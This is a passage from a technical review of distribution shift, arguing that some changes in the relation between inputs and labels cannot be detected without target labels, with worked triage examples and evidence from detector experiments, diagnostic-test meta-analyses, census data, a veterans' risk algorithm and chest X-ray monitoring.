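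In the triage example, each class has its own score and threshold, and a patient's set includes a class if the patient's score for it is at or below the threshold. The score for "ill" is 1 minus the chance of illness in the source, so the scores are 0.96, 0.8 and 0.4 for low, middle and high values. The sets should include "ill" for at least 90% of ill patients.

If 80% of target patients with high values are ill and nobody else is, a threshold of 0.4 is enough. If every patient with a low value is also ill, those patients make up 62.5% of the ill and the threshold has to rise to 0.96, even though the inputs are the same.

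A rule that works in both cases can miss at most 10% of ill patients when those with low values are ill. Even if all the patients it misses have low values, it must list "ill" for at least 84% of patients with low values. Because the rule doesn't use labels, it lists "ill" just as often when all these patients are healthy. Since 40% of patients have low values, its sets then contain on average at least 0.336 more classes per patient than necessary.

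Let m be the probability of the inputs whose labels are in doubt, θ the share of the class they would make up if they all belonged to it, and α the permitted share of misses. If θ > α, the excess is at least m(θ − α)/θ. The result covers every label-free rule, including randomized rules and those that do not use thresholds.

Labels remove the problem, and the paper calculates how many are needed. For 90% coverage of every class with 95% confidence, its audit needs at least 42 labeled cases per class to set finite thresholds when there are two classes, and at least 74 when there are sixty. If a class has fewer, the audit lists it for every case. Finite thresholds may still be too cautious, and halving their error takes about four times as many labels.

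### Worst cases and ordinary shifts

All these results concern worst cases. In Theorems 1 and 2, the labeling on which a learner fails depends on the learner, and the proofs give no reason to think such labelings are common. Ben-David and colleagues accept that domain adaptation works in practice. They conclude that its success must depend on some relationship between source and target, and call for assumptions that an expert in the subject could judge. Similarly, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* stresses that its result does not rule out good performance on shifts with a useful structure.

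A user who relies on such a structure needs an assumption that identifies the target labels, but unlabeled inputs cannot confirm any such assumption. To identify the labels, the assumption must allow only one labeling of the target inputs. Many labelings always fit those inputs, and the inputs could confirm the assumption only if all of these labelings satisfied it. Identifying assumptions differ only in how easily the inputs can refute them.

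### Sparse joint shift

The label shift assumption can fail when a disease spreads unevenly across age groups. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a weaker assumption for such cases. Under sparse joint shift, the joint distribution of the class and a few features may change in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features given these stays the same.

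*A generalized approach to label shift* gives an example with two age groups of equal size. The disease becomes rarer among the young and more common among the old, so overall prevalence stays at 0.3. The table adds the flag rates that the triage test would produce if it worked equally well in both groups.

| Age | Source prevalence | Target prevalence | Source flag rate | Target flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
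| 40 or under | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Over 40 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| All | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A monitor can see the change only by recording age, and can then solve the mixture equation for π in each age group. Among the young, 0.1 + 0.5π = 0.15 gives π = 0.1, and among the old, 0.1 + 0.5π = 0.35 gives π = 0.5. To update a patient's probabilities, the paper multiplies the source probability of each class by the ratio of that class's target prevalence to its source prevalence in the patient's age group, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For a young patient with a high value, the chance of being ill falls from 60% in the source to 40% in the target.

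Under this assumption, the share of middle values must stay at 0.30 in both groups, so the user can reject it if the inputs show a different share. A share of 0.30 would not confirm the assumption, because the reagent could have spoiled for both young and old. The user has assumed label shift within each age group instead of in the whole population.

Chen and colleagues require the user to know an upper bound on the number of shifted features, but not which features have shifted. Their identification theorem requires a form of linear independence among the remaining features. In general, this limits the shift to fewer than half of the features, because otherwise two competing explanations might share no stable feature by which to compare them.

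Under their definition, an identifiable shift allows only one distribution that satisfies the sparse joint shift assumption and fits the target inputs. Label shift is the special case in which no feature shifts, so if the target inputs lie in the mixture set, the label-shift counterpart is that distribution. Anyone who relies on an identifiable sparse joint shift will thus mistake every invisible shift for a change in prevalence.

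Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, gives another identification theorem, which amounts to inverting a confusion matrix separately for each value of the shifted features. The matrix must have an inverse for every such value. If the triage test did not respond to the disease in old people, as in an earlier example, recording age would still not reveal how many of them were ill. (Tasche's version of the condition for two classes, as printed, is too weak to exclude this case.)

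Tasche also considers whether the other features have kept their distribution given the features that shifted, which can be checked using unlabeled inputs. For example, a clinic may see more old patients while the test values at each age are distributed as before. Tasche proves that when this property holds, under the condition on the matrix, sparse joint shift and covariate shift either both hold or both fail. The property therefore doesn't favor sparse joint shift over covariate shift, and unlabeled inputs can't be used to determine whether both hold or both fail. In a counterexample, the inputs have the property but both assumptions are false. There, the target probability of one class is the square of its source probability, so a 60% chance of illness becomes 36%.

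### General conditional shift

The assumption in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* lets the inputs within every class change by a common factor:

q(x|y) = h(x) p(x|y) for every class y.

The left side is a probability distribution, so h must average exactly 1 over each source class. In the triage example, this requirement forces low and high values to change by the same factor a, and middle values by a factor b, with 0.7a + 0.3b = 1. The middle share then determines b, b determines a, and the remaining shares give the prevalence. For target shares of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the solution is the combined shift found earlier, with a prevalence of 0.383.

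The earlier figure came from a maximum-likelihood fit under label shift, which explains the agreement. If h averages 1 over each source class, the true priors satisfy the equations for the maximum of the likelihood. Conversely, if every class has a positive prior in the maximum-likelihood mixture, dividing q(x) by that mixture gives a function h that meets the requirement. Unless the user narrows the family of functions further, the inputs can therefore refute the assumption only if the best-fitting mixture leaves out a class. Input shares that would refute label shift are usually consistent with this assumption.

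If the target inputs already lie in the mixture set, h is 1 everywhere and the shift again looks like pure label shift to the user. The user therefore misses both the spoiled reagent and the earlier combination of an outbreak and a new referral rule. That combination is a factorizable joint shift, but it breaks this assumption because its factor is a third larger for the ill than for the healthy.

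The paper checks its assumption on a dataset of Alzheimer's patients, with nonsmokers as the source and smokers as the target. It estimates the factor separately for people with and without a diagnosis and finds the two sets of estimates similar. This is reasonable evidence, but the check requires the smokers' diagnoses, which are the target labels.

### Testable learning with distribution shift

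The approach in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) seems to escape these limits. It combines a learner with a test. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* describes it as giving guarantees when the source and target samples pass a test designed for the problem. The target sample has no labels, so a pass might appear to certify accuracy from the inputs alone.

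Any guarantee of low target error when the test passes must assume something about the target labels. Suppose the target inputs have exactly the source distribution, which is the most favorable case. A classifier with source error e then has target error e if the target labels follow the source pattern, and 1 − e if they are reversed. The test passes equally often in both cases because it uses only the inputs, so a guarantee below 1 − e has to exclude the reversal by assumption.

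With reversed labels, the source and target errors of every classifier add up to 1, so the joint error λ is 1. A guarantee that includes λ as a term, like the 2006 bound, still holds but is useless here. A guarantee without that term must assume that λ is small, or something equally strong, such as that a single classifier is right about both source and target. The test can take the place of d, the divergence between source and target inputs, by showing that the inputs are similar enough, but it cannot show that λ is small.

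Unlabeled target inputs also cannot rule out a small λ. For any set of inputs, the true target labels might all match the predictions of the classifier in H with the lowest source error. That classifier's target error would then be zero, and λ would equal its source error, the lowest value possible. In the triage example, λ is 0.16 if the flagged patients are exactly the ill ones and 0.60 with the spoiled reagent, although the inputs are the same.

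A labeled target sample would let the user estimate an upper limit on λ, since the source and target errors of any classifier in H add up to at least λ. But with the same labels, the user could estimate the deployed classifier's target error directly and would no longer need the bound.

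## Controlled experiments with label-free detectors

The proof that some conditional shifts cannot be detected from unlabeled inputs covers every test and every sample size, so no experiment could overturn it. But a deployed detector is a program that depends on sampling code, random seeds and chosen settings. Experimenters who have the target labels can deliberately change those labels and check whether the program behaves as the proof implies. They can also measure how much accuracy a model loses without an alarm, and trace the cause of any alarm.

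### Permuted labels and changed priors

Nguyen and colleagues ran this check on their own detector, which retrains a model to contradict its predictions. The model was TabPFN, a neural network trained on synthetic tables to classify the rows of a new table.

They altered test batches from ten datasets in two ways. First, they permuted the labels, giving all cases of one class the label of another. This shift is invisible, and its label-shift counterpart is no shift, because the inputs are unchanged. Second, they resampled each batch toward a skewed class prior, which is label shift. The table gives the detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a shifted batch higher than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is chance.

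| Dataset | Accuracy lost to permutation (points) | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, labels permuted | AUROC, priors changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| PACS | 96.7 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 91.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Covertype | 87.2 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Bank Marketing | 82.7 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Diabetes Readmission | 77.3 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
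| Credit Default | 66.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Adult Income | 64.9 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Folktables | 61.4 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| UCI Heart | 52.2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Permuting the labels cut accuracy by 52 to 98 points, but the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value on nine of the ten datasets. The experiment used only two random seeds, so differences of that size are weak evidence of a real change.

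With two classes, swapping the labels turns an accuracy of A into 1 − A, a loss of 2A − 1, so a more accurate model loses more. The 98-point loss on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, means that the model's accuracy fell from about 99% to about 1%. These figures show how much accuracy can fall without triggering an alarm, but not how much it usually falls under hidden shifts.

On Covertype, the AUROC rose to 0.79 because the detector picked up a slight change in the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues traced this change to their sampling code, which draws this dataset's test batches class by class, so permuting the labels changed which inputs it drew. The result is therefore not a counterexample. On UCI Heart, the detector scored 0.88 with no shift at all, because of a quirk in how the data were split, so its AUROC of 0.87 under the shift is not evidence of detection, though it would normally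 count as a good score.

The detector caught the change in priors on seven datasets, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00. It missed the change on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, where the inputs of the classes overlap heavily. The mixture equation explains why. With two classes, if prevalence goes from π to π′,

q(x) − p(x) = (π′ − π) [p(x|1) − p(x|0)].

The total variation distance between source and target inputs is therefore the change in prevalence times the distance between the classes. In the triage example this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the classes were only 0.05 apart, even a rise in prevalence from 0.2 to 0.8 would produce a distance of just 0.03. When classes overlap this much, the absence of an alarm is not good evidence that the priors have stayed the same.

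The changes in priors barely affected accuracy, so in this experiment the detector mostly responded to the harmless change and missed the very harmful one. It did much better on natural shifts. With false alarms held at 5%, the better of its two versions caught at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of seven harmful shifts. One of these was a natural shift in Covertype that lowered the model's accuracy by 83.5 points, and the detector caught it every time. Permuting the Covertype labels lowered accuracy by about as much, but apart from the sampling accident, there was no change in the inputs for the detector to find.

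The results on natural shifts look somewhat better than they should, because Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose the learning rate for each dataset. They report similar average performance with a fixed rate, although the TabPFN version then detected only 37% of the shifted batches on PACS, a collection of images in different styles.

### Flipped loan outcomes

Lenders wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated monitoring during this wait with 1.37 million loans that Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. A logistic regression fitted to the 2008 loans scored the loans from each later year. Four monitors either compared the features, scores or model confidence with those from 2008, or measured how uncertain the model's predictions were.

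Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onward, and left the features untouched. If the flips are random, flipping 25% of outcomes lowers a model with 80% accuracy to 65%. None of the four measures changed at all in any year. Two more simulations added the same noise to three features, one with flipped outcomes and one without, and the measures were identical in both.

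These zeros follow from the design of the experiment, not from anything about credit markets. The monitors compute fixed functions of the features, and the features were the same, so a nonzero result would have meant that labels were leaking into the code. Solozobov therefore calls the result a structural verification.

The feature monitor uses the population stability index, which measures how far a variable's distribution has moved between two periods, and raises an alarm above 0.25. In the unaltered data, the index was already 0.51 in 2009 and reached 1.96 in 2018. All four monitors signaled an alarm from 2012 onward, so the combined alert was at its maximum for seven years whether or not the outcomes had been altered. As Solozobov says, this was a stress test, since a real lender would have refitted the model.

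Solozobov also finds that the raw measures can distinguish added noise from natural drift, but only by comparing each year's data with a clean copy, which a lender would not have. In the 2013 data, adding noise with twice the standard deviation of the affected features raised the index from 1.89 to 1.94. Without any added noise, the index had risen by more than four times as much from 2012 to 2013.

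### Benchmarks for drift detectors

Concept drift is a lasting change in the distribution of data that arrive continuously. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (2024), Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues reviewed 61 publications and tested seven detectors on eleven real data streams. They state that such methods cannot detect a change in p(y|x) unless the inputs change too. They infer this from the detectors' design and did not test it.

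Lukats and colleagues could not use most of the synthetic streams in two standard software libraries, because those streams change only the rule that assigns the labels. They instead built two streams in which the inputs change as well. This was reasonable, because no label-free detector could have done better than chance on the excluded streams. But a benchmark built this way leaves out the shifts that label-free detectors are bound to miss.

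Only one of the real streams had drifts at known times with stable periods between them. The detector D3 had the best overall score on that stream, despite missing three of the five drifts, because it raised a false alarm only about once every 20,700 cases. Another detector, BNDM, found all five drifts but raised a false alarm about once every 4,900 cases.

For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues retrained a classifier after each alarm and used its accuracy to judge the detector. They show that this measure tends to favor detectors that raise more alarms. On a stream of outdoor objects, the best detector helped the classifier reach 81% accuracy, but guessing that each object has the same class as the previous one is right about 90% of the time. The classifier also learned from the true label of every case immediately after predicting it, so a high score is little evidence of how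 well a detector would work without labels.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) adds drifts to seven real streams so that the drift times are known. The added drifts include changes in the class priors, which a detector of input changes should catch, and swapped class labels, which it should miss.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) reports that a label-free detector performed about as well as a fully labeled one on ten datasets, four of them from cybersecurity. The label-free detector tracks margin density, roughly the share of inputs about which the classifier is unsure. The apparent conflict with the proof disappears if the drifts in those datasets changed that share. For example, when attackers alter their behavior to get past a filter, the inputs near the filter's decision boundary may well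 change. With permuted labels, the share would stay the same, and only the labeled detector would raise an alarm.

### Good average coverage, failing classes

A model can also fail on some classes while its average performance looks fine. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* measures this for prediction sets that should contain the true label 90% of the time. Each cell below shows the result with one threshold for all classes, followed after the arrow by the result with a separate threshold for each class. Both methods use only source labels.

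| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new camera view | 60 | 92.4% → 92.8% | 80.3% → 87.5% | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| Human actions, different dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Office-Home, clip art to real images | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to real images | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

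On Office-Home, a shared threshold covered 98.1% of cases overall but only 19.2% of those in the worst class. Shift was probably not the main cause of this gap, since separate thresholds raised coverage in the worst class to 86.4% without any target labels. This suggests that the classifier already scored some classes unusually low on clip art.

Shift is a much better explanation for the result under the change of dataset and sensor, where separate thresholds left coverage of the worst class at almost zero. On DomainNet, coverage of the worst class improved, but average coverage in the worst tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size. It was not possible to tell from the source thresholds alone which outcome to expect. A monitor without target labels could not have calculated even the average coverage.

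The paper also simulated pairs of target distributions with the same inputs but different labels. All 180 pairs of label-free outputs were identical, as its proposition on prediction sets requires.

A few target labels were not enough to improve coverage. In another test, the action-recognition model classified the actions of people it had not seen before. Separate source thresholds covered 79.3% of cases in the worst tenth of classes, while thresholds based on 19 target labels per class covered only 75.7%. Matching the source thresholds took about 42 target labels per class, or roughly 2,500 in all. If a shift is mild, a large source sample can be more useful than a small target one.

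### Accuracy estimates that usually work

The best evidence for label-free monitoring comes from accuracy estimation. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves that no method can work for every shift, but it also proposes a method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), that works well on many. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate on the source, 90% of source cases are above the threshold. If 80% of target cases are above the same threshold, ATC estimates a target accuracy of 80%.

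The paper reports that ATC's accuracy estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The table shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for ATC with an entropy-based confidence score and for the best of four earlier methods.

| Shift | ATC | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.80 | 5.76 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 2.85 | 4.77 |
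| FMoW, satellite images | 2.72 | 4.31 |
| RxRx1, cell images | 4.47 | 4.84 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 4.21 | 9.87 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 11.39 | 23.53 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 18.26 | 29.31 |

An error of 0.8 points on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, would satisfy most users. The errors are much larger when the target contains new subgroups, such as dog breeds that were absent from the training data. The inputs within the class change because the mix of subgroups changes, as with bacterial and viral pneumonia. ATC was still the best method on these shifts, but its estimates were off by 18 points on average, which makes them of little use for deciding whether to keep a model running.

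The paper analyzes a simple model that helps explain both results. Suppose one feature is between 1 and 5 in class 1 and between −5 and −1 in class 0. A second feature is either 3 or −3, and its sign matches the class in 90% of source cases. The classifier adds the two features and predicts class 1 if the sum is positive. It errs when the second feature has the wrong sign and the first is too small in magnitude to outweigh it. This happens in half of the remaining 10% of source cases, or 5% overall. The sum is also within 1 of zero in 5% of source cases, so ATC sets its threshold at that distance from zero.

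If the second feature matches the class in only 60% of cases, the true error rises to 20%. The share of sums within 1 of zero also rises to 20%, so ATC is exactly right, even though this is a conditional shift. Suppose instead that the second feature still matches the class in 90% of cases, but the first weakens to between 1 and 3 in class 1 and between −3 and −1 in class 0. The classifier then errs whenever the second feature does not match the class, so the true error is 10%. The share of sums within 1 of zero is still 5%, so ATC estimates only half the true error.

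ATC would do far worse on the permuted labels. Permuting the labels doesn't change the inputs, so ATC's estimate of accuracy on Waterbirds would still be about 99%, when the true accuracy is about 1%.

### When label shift holds only roughly

Strict label shift is rare. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for example, the share of positive cases changed, but so did treatment, the age of patients and the virus itself. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) use this example in *RLSbench* to motivate relaxed label shift, under which the class priors may change in any way but the class-conditional distributions change only a little.

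The experimenters tested 13 domain adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target data from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The changes within classes came from the datasets, and the experimenters changed the class priors by resampling the target. Popular methods often did better than a classifier trained only on source data when the priors stayed the same, but often did worse when the priors changed severely.

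Two corrections helped. One balances the classes during training, using the model's predictions in place of the missing target labels. The other estimates the target priors and reweights the final classifier to match. Together they often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the priors had changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point otherwise. This is good evidence that correcting for label shift can be worthwhile even when the label-shift assumption does not hold exactly.

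It does not help a user decide whether the label shift assumption holds closely enough. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between class-conditional distributions is hard to verify with finite samples, and they do not establish how small it is in their own datasets. Their design also changes the priors independently of the changes within classes, so the two would cancel only by chance. Such canceling makes a shift invisible, as when a test becomes less sensitive while an outbreak grows.

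### Favorable shifts

Later work has mostly tried to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe several methods that, like theirs, measure how easily a model can be made to disagree with itself on new data, including Detectron (2023) and a method by Rosenfeld and Garg that comes with error bounds. Solozobov describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had their detector raise an alarm only when the model's confidence had dropped. It then raised no alarm on 83% of harmless batches, up from 50%, while its detection rate on harmful ones fell from 80% to 77%. This makes alarms more useful, but none of these methods would raise an alarm more often if the labels were permuted.

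A good benchmark result shows that changes in the inputs reliably tracked changes in accuracy in the shifts tested. The result would have been bad if the same inputs had had different labels, so success depends on the shifts as well as the method. A user who expects the same success in a new deployment needs some reason to think that its shifts resemble those in the benchmark.

That is doubtful for many deployments. The accuracy-estimation benchmark, for example, consists largely of images labeled by what they show. The right label for such an image can hardly change, since a blurred or sketched dog is still a dog. But a loan application does not show whether the borrower will default, and a triage value does not show whether the patient is ill, so the relation between input and label can change without any visible sign in the inputs.

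Experience with labeled shifts may not carry over to new ones either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* adjusted an earlier method based on average confidence, using labeled target data with familiar subgroups. On new subgroups of Living-17, the adjustment reduced the average error from 24 points to 13. Unadjusted ATC had an average error of 10 points.

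## Evidence from deployed systems and real data

An invisible shift can be detected only by comparing outcomes with inputs from the same period. Published cases therefore come from settings that collect outcomes anyway, such as diagnostic accuracy studies, national health systems and stock markets.

Even when outcomes are known, proving that a shift could not be detected from unlabeled inputs requires showing both that the inputs changed within a class and that the new inputs still fit a mixture of the source classes. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers a test for the first condition, along with separate tests for changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x). Field studies often measure only a loss of accuracy or a change in p(y|x).

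### Diagnostic tests whose accuracy varies with prevalence

The largest body of evidence comes from medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, so under label shift neither would vary with prevalence.

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analyzed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. They divided the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence. Compared with the lowest quarter, the odds that a test detected an ill person were 17%, 32% and 47% higher in the second, third and highest quarters. The odds that it correctly cleared a healthy person were 26%, 35% and 53% lower. An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, which they cite, also found lower specificity at higher prevalence but no clear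 pattern for sensitivity.

If prevalence in the triage example doubled to 0.4 and the test's odds changed as they did between the lowest and highest quarters, sensitivity would rise from 0.60 to 0.69 and specificity would fall from 0.90 to 0.81. The classifier would then flag 39% of patients, and a monitor who assumed label shift would estimate prevalence at 0.58 instead of 0.4.

These are differences between studies, not changes over time in one clinic. Murad and colleagues give several possible reasons for them. Specialist clinics see sicker patients, whose disease is easier to detect. An imperfect reference standard can also make a test look less accurate than it is, by an amount that depends on prevalence. Still, the pattern is good evidence that a change in prevalence often comes with a change within the classes. Only 7 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the data had analyzed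 subgroups by prevalence.

Nobody checked whether the inputs stayed in the mixture set, and the published counts are hardly enough to check this, because they record only positive and negative results and leave no extra equation for a consistency test.

### A moving population and a moving definition

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* simulates one mechanism that could produce this pattern. In the simulation, people count as ill if a continuous measurement exceeds a threshold, and prevalence changes because the population's average measurement shifts. As prevalence falls, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, each varying by about 30%.

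The missing check is possible in a small version of this model. Suppose the measurement follows a standard normal distribution, the top fifth of people count as ill, and the test adds an independent error with the same spread. A test value above 1 is positive. Prevalence can then double either because the population's average rises or because doctors lower the threshold for illness.

| | Source | Average rises | Threshold falls |
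|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Specificity | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Positive results | 24% | 39% | 24% |
| Prevalence estimated under label shift | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

If the average rises, the distribution of test values leaves the mixture set. Under label shift, no value could become more than five times as common, even if everyone were ill, but raising the average multiplies the frequency of the highest values by a factor that has no upper limit. Such values are rare, though, so a test of fit that sorts the values into eight groups would need roughly 1,500 patients for a power of 0.8. A monitor who recorded only positive and negative results would never detect the change.

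Lowering the threshold for illness changes who counts as ill, but not the patients or their test values. The input distribution therefore stays in the mixture set, and the label shift that matches it is a shift of zero. The medical test now misses more than half of the people who count as ill, and no statistical test on the inputs can detect this.

Such changes happen, but it is hard to say how often. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, list updated diagnostic criteria among the reasons the prevalence of an outcome changes. Murad and colleagues say their result may be due to differences in the stringency of the reference standard. Neither study measures the effect separately.

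A new definition is easier to handle than most invisible shifts because somebody usually announces it. A developer who has kept the underlying measurements can relabel the old cases and recalculate the model's accuracy before any new outcome arrives. The inputs may also shift later if the new definition changes which patients doctors refer.

### Census and traffic data across places and years

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained models in one state, city or year and tested them in another. In 169 pairs of source and target, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and in 87% of these pairs they attributed more than half of the loss to changes in p(y|x). (The paper's introduction says 80%.)

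Their method compares the source and target on a shared set of inputs, giving the most weight to inputs that are common in both. It attributes any difference in error on these shared inputs to a change in p(y|x), and the rest of the difference to a change in the inputs. The table shows the examples they selected for closer study.

| Prediction task | Source → target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share attributed to p(y\|x) |
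|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger → older (resampled) | 11.2 | 0% |

Label shift also changes p(y|x), so these figures are not the share of conditional shifts. In the triage example, label shift raises a high-value patient's chance of illness from 0.6 to 0.8. Applied to that example, the method gives low, middle and high values weights of about 0.45, 0.30 and 0.24. Under pure label shift, the classifier's error rate at these values changes by 0.06, 0.20 and −0.20. The weighted average is 0.039, so the method attributes 65% of the total loss of 0.06 to p(y|x). The share is 0% under covariate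 shift and 91% when the reagent has spoiled. A share of 65% is well within the table's range, so some of the 169 pairs could be largely changes in class frequencies. For instance, far fewer people may earn over $50,000 in Puerto Rico than in California.

The pairs are also a selected sample, because Liu and colleagues counted only those with a large loss. They did not check whether any target inputs lay in the mixture set. Places as different as New York and Bogotá probably differ in ways that no mixture of the source classes could reproduce. If so, a consistency test would have rejected label shift, but it would not have shown how much accuracy the model had lost.

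The row most like ordinary monitoring follows public insurance from 2010 to 2017, and changes in p(y|x) account for only 13% of the loss in that row. Liu and colleagues found that input changes were prominent only in this comparison over time. This is mildly encouraging for people who monitor one model in one place, but it is a single example.

The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again found that changes in p(y|x) were the most common kind of shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) studies 7,650 shifts between places in three census datasets. It attributes the frequency of such changes in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. For example, a person's income depends on the local economy, which the census form does not record.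 Recording the missing variable would partly fix the problem.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the inputs where p(y|x) had changed most. Between California and Puerto Rico, it changed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs. The researchers suggest collecting target labels for such inputs first. But the search requires some target labels, and they used 4,000 cases from each new location.

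### A risk score for US veterans

Kolla and colleagues studied an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict whether a patient will die or enter a hospital within 90 days. They followed more than 5 million veterans a year, using risk scores from December 2016 to December 2020. The health system ranks the predicted risks and treats the top tenth as high risk.

The last column of the table gives the values that label shift alone would have produced in 2020 with a fixed cut-off, calculated from the 2016 error rates and the 2020 prevalence.

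| | 2016 | 2020 | 2020 under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of the outcome | 3.76% | 2.97% | 2.97% |
| Veterans flagged | 9.99% | 9.99% | 9.68% |
| Sensitivity | 48.4% | 47.8% | 48.4% |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| Flagged veterans with the outcome | 18.2% | 14.2% | 14.9% |

The share of flagged veterans who died or entered a hospital fell by four percentage points, and the lower prevalence explains more than four fifths of the drop. Most of the remainder comes from the ranking, because the algorithm still flagged a tenth of veterans even though fewer had the outcome. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the higher false positive rate added 18,288 false positives in 2020, and the gap between 9.99% and 9.68% accounts for about 17,000 of these.

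Overall accuracy was 89.87% in both years. The ranking fixes the flag rate, so black-box shift estimation applied to the flags would also have given the same prevalence estimate, 3.76%, in both years.

The raw predictions were more informative. Kolla and colleagues did not test whether these predictions fit a mixture of the source classes, but their summary figures suggest that the predictions did not. Veterans with the outcome tend to have higher predicted risks, so a change in prevalence alone would move the mean and the median in the same direction. The mean stayed at 3.7%, while the median rose from 1.7% to 1.9% and the standard deviation fell from 6.3 to 5.9 percentage points. An increase in prevalence large enough to raise the median this much would have raised the mean by about one percentage point. The predictions, and therefore the inputs, were almost certainly no longer a mixture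 of the source classes. With 5 million people, a consistency test on the raw predictions would very probably have rejected label shift.

Monitoring the inputs would also have broadly indicated when performance changed. Neither the inputs nor the performance changed notably between 2016 and 2018, and both changed during the pandemic, when 19 inputs shifted, including office visits, hospital stays and laboratory values. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without the inputs they suspected, its performance declined just as much, so the input shifts reflected the disruption that year but did not necessarily cause the decline.

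The meaning of the outcome may also have changed. Kolla and colleagues mention that quarantine measures can reduce hospital admissions. A veteran who was as sick as before but stayed at home would be counted as not having the outcome, much as if the definition of illness had been narrowed. Kolla and colleagues did not measure changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so it is unclear how much of the fall in prevalence came from this change in meaning.

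### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) applied a model that detects 14 findings to 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. Their detector compared image features and the model's outputs with those from earlier X-rays. It raised an alarm when the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, although the model's average AUROC remained stable.

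The alarm may still have been correct. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it can stay the same while the share of positive predictions that are correct falls, as happened with the veterans' algorithm. In a further experiment that changed the mix of hospital sites, the average measures changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more.

Kore and colleagues tested whether anything had changed, not whether some mixture of the source classes still fit the inputs, so it is unknown whether these inputs fell outside the set of such mixtures. X-rays of a new disease might well fall outside it. But if COVID-19 pneumonia looked enough like earlier pneumonia, a monitor could have classified it as a rise in familiar findings.

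The detector also needed large samples. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a simulated rise in the share of male patients only when the rise reached 40%, and with 500 images it never did. A small clinic can take months to collect 4,000 new X-rays, and some outcomes may be known by then.

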